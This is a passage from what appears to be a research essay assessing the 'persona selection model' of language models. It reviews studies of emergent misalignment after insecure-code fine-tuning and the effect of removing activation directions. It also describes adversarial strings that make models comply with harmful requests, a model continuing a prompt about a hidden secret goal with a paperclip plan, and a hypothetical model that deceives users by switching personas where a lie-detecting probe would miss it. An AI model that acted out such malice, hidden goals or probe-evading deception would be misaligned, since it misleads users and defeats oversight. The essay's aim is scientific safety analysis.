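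Nadaf set out to test whether the spread comes from the model inferring the author or is a by-product of training. The experiments used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same replies after two system prompts, one describing a reckless speaker and the other a cautious one. The differences in activation gave a small set of directions for each of four subjects. These sets overlapped 657 times as much as random ones would, so the four subjects shared a large part of the representation.

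Nadaf then removed these directions from the activations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to none, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. These results are evidence against the idea that harmful training creates the link between subjects from scratch. But a direction that distinguishes reckless from cautious speakers on every subject may be the shared direction that the simpler explanation assumes. Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so we would not expect misalignment to spread from that task to other subjects.

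Two of Nadaf's other results are hard to interpret. Spreading the same amount of bad data over four subjects increased broad misalignment. Nadaf treats this as evidence for author inference, but the calculation with u and m shows that training on more subjects can have this effect without any inference. Nadaf also failed to reproduce the contrast between the teaching dataset and ordinary insecure code. Models trained on the teaching dataset gave misaligned answers 4.5% to 8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% to 5.2% for models trained on ordinary insecure code. All these measurements come from one model.

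*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) more directly compares training on data showing an evil character with training on incorrect advice. It reports that the evil-character data produced stronger and more consistent misalignment, with less damage to the model's general abilities. The incorrect advice produced almost no misalignment, unlike in Wang and colleagues' experiments. The comparison supports the view that character matters, but openly evil replies would also be a clearer training signal for a general harmful direction.

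Costa and Vicente describe a 2026 study by Mingxuan Li and co-authors that also counts against the idea that fine-tuning simply switches the model's character. In the study, a question's distance from the centre of the training data, measured before fine-tuning, predicted harmful answers afterwards. Prompting a model to play an evil character produced a different relationship between distance and harm. If fine-tuning had simply selected that character, the two relationships should have been similar.

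### Whether the other characters stay the same

Costa and Vicente provide the closest test of the prediction that each persona keeps its own habits. They had models play 100 characters, such as a tour guide specialising in Himalayan plants, and rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. Each character rated each statement ten times. The researchers compared the original versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two Qwen models with versions trained on insecure and secure code.

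After training on insecure code, the characters gave more extreme ratings. In GPT-4o, the share of zeros and fives rose from 19% to 73%, compared with 48% after secure code. Costa and Vicente also measured repeatability, defined as the inverse of the average spread between repeated ratings. Across the four models, it fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so most of the drop did not come from the harmful examples.

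They conclude that fine-tuning damages the model's ability to keep characters distinct, and perhaps also changes how much weight the model gives to a dark Assistant. In one of the Qwen models, the activations for 1,000 characters also varied along fewer directions after training on insecure code. The difference was clearest near the output, where the measured dimensionality fell by 10.5%.

If the ratings for a named character come from a single component, a change in those ratings after fine-tuning refutes pure reweighting. But a prompt to play a tour guide may not isolate one component. The ratings might come from the Assistant playing a tour guide, and would then change if the Assistant did. An even mixture of two steady characters who disagree also gives less repeatable answers than either character alone. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's repeated ratings differed by at least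 four points for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and statement, compared with none before training. Switching between characters could produce such differences.

The researchers sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which may also have exaggerated the changes because it multiplies the log-odds between two ratings by ten. If fine-tuning lowered the probability of the preferred rating from 62% to 52%, its frequency in the samples would fall from 99% to about 69%.

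Costa and Vicente also tested something close to the prediction that new behaviour stays within the range of the old characters. The original models rated care and fairness lower when they played toxic characters. Most of the models trained on insecure code still rated both highly when they answered without a role. The toxic characters tested therefore do not explain the new ratings, though some other character might.

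### Changes that reweighting may not explain

Marks and colleagues call the strict conditioning view "somewhat too strong" and give evidence against it from Anthropic's own models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message that offered two tasks, to be chosen by a coin toss, and stopped just before the result. Heads meant calculating the chance that two dice add up to 7, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply as effectively as possible. Claude continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

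The researchers repeated the test in 50 versions, pairing five tasks the model prefers with five it avoids and swapping heads and tails. In many versions, the post-trained model still favoured the more agreeable outcome, while the base model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. Post-training had apparently changed the model's predictions about a coin in someone else's message. If training had only identified the Assistant's character, those predictions should have stayed near 50%, because the Assistant does not control the coin. Reweighting the base model's mixture of authors could still produce the result if the mixture included an author whose coins land in the Assistant's favour, but that author would have to be listed as a candidate before anyone saw the result.

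Marks and colleagues also cite studies that found features specific to post-trained models. In one study, these made up less than 1% of all features. Such features often relate to refusals, false information, questions about the model's emotions or the format of the dialogue. Their small number fits the more general finding that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually work well on its post-trained version. They could still have a large influence, since a single refusal feature could affect the responses to a large share of harmful requests.

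The evidence on whether fine-tuning can teach new abilities is mixed. Marks and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Donoway and co-authors in which small pretrained models appeared to learn to solve difficult chess puzzles from scratch during fine-tuning. If none of the original characters could solve the puzzles, reweighting them could not produce a model that can. But Guo and co-authors found that language models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are uncommon in pretraining text, as one would expect if fine-tuning mostly brings out existing abilities.

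## Whether the persona view can be falsified

Experiments can contradict the strict view that fine-tuning only reweights existing characters, and some already have. Marks and colleagues' persona selection model (PSM) is looser, which makes it more plausible but harder to refute.

### What PSM claims and disclaims

Marks and colleagues add two claims to the idea that post-training updates a distribution over personas. The first is that post-training leaves a distribution, so chance and the content of a conversation still affect which version of the Assistant appears. The second is that the Assistant's traits largely determine how the post-trained model behaves, so asking what the Assistant would do is a good way to predict a reply.

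They also list what PSM does not claim:

- The Assistant's character need not explain everything an AI assistant does.
- Post-training can teach new abilities, such as the syntax for calling a software tool. On their account, the model learns that the Assistant knows this syntax.
- The Assistant need not be the same in every context. A prompt containing many examples of compliance with harmful requests can make it comply too, because the examples are strong evidence that this Assistant complies with everything.
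- The model need not stay in character. Some assistants, when users ask them to repeat one word many times, eventually produce text that resembles pretraining data.
- The model may play the Assistant badly.

Marks and colleagues say it would count against PSM if a model behaved in ways extremely unlike real people, fictional characters or any other persona in the training data. They admit that this is often difficult to judge.

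PSM is hard to falsify partly because its personas include fictional machines. The researchers began Claude Opus 4's hidden reasoning with a phrase about not revealing a secret goal, and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips, a standard goal of dangerous AIs in stories. They count this as evidence for PSM because post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded that particular goal. The inference is reasonable, but it means that alien or mechanical behaviour does not automatically count against PSM. One reader of their post suggested that even an automated weather station has a persona. If everything that has ever produced text qualifies, any text will resemble some persona, and PSM becomes as hard to refute as a mixture with one character for each possible text.

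### Explaining a result after seeing it

Another reader objected that PSM could have explained the opposite of emergent misalignment equally well. Most people who write insecure code are careless and mean no harm. If training on such code had made a model sloppy but not malicious, defenders of PSM could have said the model had correctly inferred that the programmer was careless.

One of the authors replied that the training examples do not look like ordinary carelessness. The critic disagreed, noting that programmers sometimes remove all restrictions on who can use a file just to make error messages go away. The author then estimated that about a sixth of the training examples remove these restrictions without being asked, and quoted another example that uses a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data.

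Whether PSM predicts broad malice or mere sloppiness depends on how much more likely a malicious programmer is than a careless one to write each training example, a ratio that nobody in the discussion had measured. Suppose careless programmers who write insecure code outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1. If both kinds are equally likely to write each example, the probability of a malicious programmer stays at or below 1%. If a malicious programmer is 1.8 times as likely to write each example, eight examples are enough to make malice the more probable explanation under exact Bayesian updating.

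Researchers could estimate the ratio before any fine-tuning by instructing the base model to write as each kind of programmer and recording the probability it assigns to the training examples. PSM would then predict one of the two outcomes, and the other would count against it. The critic admitted that it is harder to explain both possible outcomes of the experiment with archaic bird names, because few people alive today write like that.

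### Mistakes that no character would make

Marks and colleagues discuss several cases that seem to conflict with PSM. For example, some assistants that could do advanced mathematics have said that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, a mistake few people with that ability would make.

To explain such errors, they ask readers to imagine a story in which a character says that water boils at 50°C. They give three readings:

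1. The author knew the right temperature and wanted the character to be wrong.
2. The author could not write the character any better, perhaps because the author also thought that water boils at 50°C.
3. The line has some other purpose, such as sending readers a code in the digits.

Only the third reading would count against PSM if something like it were true of a language model, because the text would no longer be an attempt to portray a character. Marks and colleagues think most strange mistakes fit one of the first two readings. When an assistant miscounts the Rs in "strawberry", for example, it is probably because the network itself does not have the right count.

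This explanation makes new predictions. If the network cannot compare 9.11 with 9.9, every character it plays should fail, including a mathematics professor, and the error should disappear once the network gains the ability. If the professor gets it right and the Assistant gets it wrong, limited ability is not the cause. A defender of the persona view could then switch to the first reading, that the model portrays the Assistant as bad at decimals. That is also testable, because such an Assistant should make related mistakes. But a defender who chooses between the two readings after seeing the results can explain any pattern of errors.

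When the researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 3 + 5 = 8?", the model confirmed in its hidden reasoning that the sum was correct. In its visible reply, it first called the sum incorrect, then apologised and called it true. Limited ability cannot explain this, because the model had already reached the right answer.

A sequence-level mixture of consistent characters does not predict this either. If one character always denied simple sums and another always answered correctly, some conversations would contain a denial and others a confirmation, but no conversation would contain both. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model has learned two conflicting things about the Assistant, that it is knowledgeable and that it answers "No" to simple yes-or-no sums, perhaps because they look like trick questions. They compare the result to an actor receiving contradictory stage directions.

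The trick-question explanation is testable. If it is right, the denials should become rarer when the prompt makes clear that a child is checking homework, and a character with no reason to suspect a trick should not produce them. A reader suggested a simpler explanation, that "No" is a good first guess because most equations of this form are false. If so, the bias toward "No" should also appear in other characters and in the base model. The comparison with a confused actor adds nothing to these predictions because it fits any contradiction.

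Nonsense strings are a harder case for PSM. Automated searches can find strings of words and symbols that make a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. Marks and colleagues propose that such a string exploits a fault in the network, much as getting an author drunk would change how a character behaves. They doubt that the model treats the string as evidence about the Assistant's character.

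The second part of their account does make a prediction. The search selects strings that make the reply begin with a phrase like "Sure, here's", and once a reply has begun that way, a compliant Assistant is the most probable speaker. Forcing the same opening without the string should therefore work too, and it often does. Forcing a refusal as the opening while leaving the string in place should remove most of the effect. By contrast, the claim that the string exploits a fault does not predict which strings will work. Another reader asked why the string could not instead have indicated to the model that the Assistant wants to please. PSM is compatible with both explanations, so the success of these attacks does not test it until someone chooses one explanation.

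### When the Assistant's preferences appear elsewhere

In the coin-flip experiment, the coin in a user's message tended to land in favour of the task Claude prefers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject whenever the researchers gave it unfinished instructions for making anthrax, even though the document contained no Assistant.

Marks and colleagues consider several explanations for this. On what they call the shoggoth view, named after an alien creature, the network has its own goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. If so, the network may have acquired the Assistant's preferences. On the operating-system view, the network has no goals and only runs the characters. Defenders of this view can appeal to "persona leakage", in which post-training strengthens the Assistant's traits in everything the model writes. Alternatively, the model may have learned to tell stories in which events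 go the way the Assistant would like.

All of these views can explain the experiment's result, so it does not favour any of them. Their predictions differ in new cases. If the Assistant's traits leak into other characters, a villain written by Claude should be more honest and polite than the same villain written by the base model. A coin has no traits, so leakage can explain the coin result only if the user in the text is misreporting the toss. To test this, a researcher could have the text describe a machine that tosses the coin and prints the outcome. If the printed outcomes also favour Claude's preferred task, storytelling explains the result better than leakage does.

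Without a prediction of where leakage will occur, the idea mainly protects PSM from falsification. When given the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat format, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as part of a data file, as a base model might. Marks and colleagues treat this as evidence that the network has no goals outside the Assistant. The absence of the Assistant's traits outside a dialogue thus supports one version of PSM, while their presence is explained as leakage, so neither observation can count for or against PSM without that prediction.

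A model's text could always sound like some character and still serve a goal that no character has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play a dishonest Alice, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know about them, so the assistant would deceive the user although neither character lies. A probe that detects lying characters might catch Alice's lie but miss the switch to Bob. Asking about events from 2023 in the same conversation would expose the switch, because Bob wouldn't know about them, while a dishonest Alice would lie only about the Olympics.

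Marks and colleagues warn that features a model kept from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features it learned from scratch in post-training, which could bias evidence from inside networks. If half the features that matter were new, and current methods found 80% of the old ones but only 10% of the new ones, about 89% of the features found would be old, and the model would seem to have learned little in post-training. The same bias could affect the finding that fewer than 1% of features are specific to post-trained models. Researchers could estimate the bias by deliberately training a mechanism into a model and checking how often their tools recover it.

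### What a persona is supposed to be

Some defenders of simulator theory would consider most of these tests irrelevant, because on their reading the simulation was always the text itself, which grows one token at a time, and not a process inside the network. On this view, the network supplies the rule for each step, as the laws of physics do for a planet's motion. A probe that found no trace of a character in the network would not contradict this view.

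Others concede that calling language models simulators is no more accurate than calling them next-token predictors, but they value the term because it compresses several ideas into a few words and helps people write better prompts. The term still implies that a system will adopt whatever style its input suggests, and this claim could be false even though it concerns only outputs. For example, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, cannot take the first 20 moves of a game by Magnus Carlsen and continue in his style, because its training rewarded winning and not imitation. A language model can at least attempt this.

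*Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes realism, simulationism and fictionalism as views about what exists when a model takes on a persona. It objects to realism on the grounds that nobody can explain how training would give a model the persona's own mental states. Simulationism, if taken literally, raises difficult conceptual questions. A fictionalist doesn't have to accept either view. A reader can predict what Sherlock Holmes will do next without believing that anyone has his thoughts, and can do the same with the Assistant. In *Fictionalism and the folk*, Toon (2016) develops a broader view of minds in general, on which talk of mental states is useful even if there are none.

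The best case for realism is the "interpretationist" version that *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026) defends, in which characters are entities with minds that persist psychologically through a conversation. Interpretationism is roughly the view that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them makes good sense of its behaviour, so this version does not require a hidden person in the network. If this view is right, the fictionalist's success in predicting the Assistant is a reason to say that the Assistant has beliefs.

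*Chatting with Bots* (2024) raises a different objection to fictionalism, aimed at Mallory's 2023 proposal that chatbot users are playing a kind of make-believe. The objection is that people can also pretend a calculator is speaking to them, so fictionalism misses what separates an advanced chatbot from a calculator. A fictionalist can answer that the chatbot supports a much richer game, in which the program's behaviour determines far more about the character. But that answer depends on facts about the program, and those facts need an explanation that is not itself part of the fiction.

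All three views are compatible with the same conversations, so no transcript can show which is right. The main practical advice in *Fictionalism about Personas* is for interpretability researchers to separate properties of the model from properties of its characters, and this advice has testable implications. In the experiments with historical figures, the models' internal representation of truth barely changed when they were prompted to play a role. This is awkward for a realist who thinks the model itself takes on the figure's beliefs, but less so for an interpretationist, who attributes those beliefs to the character based on what it says and does.

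### Reasoning, reinforcement learning and self-models

Some critics accept part of PSM but doubt that characters are the right unit. In a comment on the newsletter pauldfr, one critic suspects that talk of personas comes from a misguided search for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model. The critic would instead attribute beliefs and desires to separate agents, roughly one per conversation. Explaining why two conversations differ would then not require a distribution over characters. However, PSM is meant to predict how a new conversation will go, and the critic's alternative would not do that by itself.

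*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* grants that PSM is roughly true but argues that persona theory is an incomplete account of how AI behaves. One argument concerns reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they reply. In a simple version of this process, the model generates an answer, writes "wait", generates another, and after a few rounds selects the best one. No character is needed to explain this loop, though a persona can still affect which answers the model generates and which one it selects. In the essay's example, a robot wants coffee, and a baby is between it and the coffee machine. A friendly character either doesn't think of kicking the baby aside or rejects the idea.

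The essay's other argument is about reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks. Enough of this training might make a model far more capable than any person or character in its pretraining text. The model would then have to extrapolate how the Assistant behaves at that level, and the rewards might shape the extrapolation more than any existing character does. A reader replied that the motives built up earlier in training would probably persist, since nothing forces them to change suddenly when the model passes human ability.

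Marks and colleagues also expect that much more post-training could weaken PSM. They report no intuitive sense that PSM became a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew substantially. Such an intuition is weak evidence, particularly from people who already find PSM useful.

*Role-playing vs Self-modelling* questions whether the Assistant is just one more role. Its author still finds the ideas of simulators and role-play useful but has moved towards a different picture. Its central example is an exchange between the philosopher David Chalmers and Jack Lindsey, a co-author of PSM, about whether a model's relation to the Assistant differs from its relation to a character like John F. Kennedy. Lindsey replied that many people expect post-training to separate the two, but that a good deal of evidence suggests it does not.

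People learn who they are partly by observing their past behaviour and reflecting on it. This involves inference, but few would describe it as narrowing down a fixed list of personalities. On the alternative view, a model that learns about its earlier outputs might likewise form a description of itself that matches no character in its training data, and then act on it. Researchers could test this by training a model on accurate reports of its own unusual habits. If the model has a self-model, the reports should change how it behaves as the Assistant even when they fit no familiar kind of person. PSM also allows for this, because under PSM documents about the Assistant are evidence about its character. The two views make different predictions only if defenders of PSM specify which combinations of traits pretraining made available.

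### Dennett's patterns and the cost of a description

Even if all of these views can fit the existing results, some may do so more concisely. In his 1991 essay "Real Patterns", the philosopher Daniel Dennett proposes that data contain a pattern if some description of them is shorter than an item-by-item list. The description can be imperfect, as long as it is still shorter than that list after the exceptions are added.

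Dennett's main example is the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid switch on and off according to a simple rule. Five cells in a certain arrangement, called a glider, appear to travel diagonally across the grid. Anyone who recognises gliders can predict where they will be without working out every cell, though the prediction may fail when a glider hits something. Dennett holds that beliefs are real in a similar sense, because attributing them describes a person's behaviour more compactly. He also accepts that two observers can find different patterns in the same data, one simpler and one with fewer exceptions, and that there may be no further fact about which is right.

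Minimum description length is a statistical method that makes the trade-off exact. It scores a description by the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to encode the data using it. An outcome that the description gives probability p takes −log₂(p) bits to encode, so the data take fewer bits when the description predicts them well.

The earlier mixture of a harmful and a harmless character shows how this limits the number of characters. Describing that mixture takes one weight and two rates. Suppose there are 1,000 conversations with ten answers each, and each number in a description takes 10 bits to state.

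| Description | Numbers needed | Bits to state them | Bits for the answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rate for all answers | 1 | 10 | 6,970 | 6,980 |
| Two characters | 3 | 30 | 2,310 | 2,340 |
| One character for each possible set of ten answers | 1,023 | 10,230 | 2,310 | 12,540 |

Listing the answers at one bit each takes 10,000 bits. A description that uses two characters is about three-quarters shorter. The description with a character for every set of answers predicts just as well, but it is longer than the list, so by Dennett's standard it captures no pattern. This answers part of Nardo's objection that any decomposition will do, since most decompositions add more bits than they save. Comparing lengths does not separate coins A and B from their 80/20 blends, which need about as many numbers and give the same predictions.

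The explanations that protect PSM can also weaken its predictions. Suppose a version of PSM reserves 10% of its probability for badly played replies but spreads it evenly over a million possible odd replies. Each odd reply that occurs then adds a penalty of about 23 bits. An account of the model's limitations that narrowed the possible errors to a thousand would reduce the penalty to about 13 bits. An added assumption is therefore justified when it makes particular errors more probable. If it only permits them, each new error counts heavily against the theory.

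### A scored comparison

We can therefore accept a redescription without any evidence about the network's internals if its few components, fixed in advance, predict unseen behaviour better than a rival description with as many adjustable parameters. Of the four steps from description to cause, this would establish prediction but not tracking.

The researcher would first fix the personas by a stated rule. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gives an example. The study ran Gemma-3-27B on the same 500 tasks with 15 persona prompts, and once without any, and estimated how much the model preferred each task under each prompt. It then selected six personas that measurably changed these preferences and were spread out, to avoid near-copies. This was done to test whether a probe works across personas, but the same rule would stop a researcher from choosing a villain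 persona after seeing the results.

Suppose the list contains three personas. For every question, the researcher asks the language model to play each persona and records its answer probabilities. The persona model then has two adjustable numbers, because the three weights add up to 1. The researcher estimates them from one set of ordinary conversations. In each new conversation, the researcher uses Bayes' rule to update the weights after the first few answers, then uses the persona model to predict the answers to questions left out of the fitting.

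A fair rival to the persona view would be a model with two traits, such as recklessness and rudeness. The researcher measures how much each trait shifts the log-odds of every answer. The strength of each trait varies between conversations along a bell curve, independently of the other trait, and the widths of the two curves are the model's adjustable parameters. The trait model also updates on the first few answers, so it can explain why one reckless answer makes another more likely, but it does not link recklessness to rudeness.

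The two models make different predictions about that link. In a simple example, there are only two personas with equal weights, a villain who is reckless and rude and a helper who is careful and polite. Each acts in character 90% of the time. The conversation contains one question that tests recklessness and one that tests rudeness. The two answers fit the same persona 82% of the time under the persona model and 50% of the time under the trait model.

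| Outcome | Persona model's cost | Trait model's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both answers fit the same persona | 1.29 bits | 2 bits |
| The answers fit different personas | 3.47 bits | 2 bits |

The persona model has the lower average log loss if the answers fit the same persona in more than about 67% of conversations. If the true figure is 82%, its loss is lower by about 0.32 bits per conversation, or 320 bits over 1,000 conversations. If the traits are independent, its loss is higher by 0.38 bits per conversation.

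The held-out questions should differ in wording and subject from those used for fitting, since a persona is supposed to govern many kinds of text. Zhou and colleagues set a precedent for several other safeguards when they tested whether persona effects carried over between models. They used shuffled data and added noise as controls, corrected for the number of pairings tested, and ran an independent replication on separate questions. In the comparison of personas with traits, shuffling which answers belong to which persona should remove the persona model's advantage. If it doesn't, the advantage comes from something other than the personas.

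If one list of personas does worse in the comparison, a defender of the persona view can always propose another. That is legitimate as long as the new list is tested on new conversations and the description length includes the bits needed to select it. Choosing the best of 1,000 lists adds about 10 bits, which a real advantage would quickly outweigh. Researchers could also run the same comparison on successive versions of a model during reinforcement learning. If the critics are right that such training moves models away from characters, the persona model should save fewer bits with each version.
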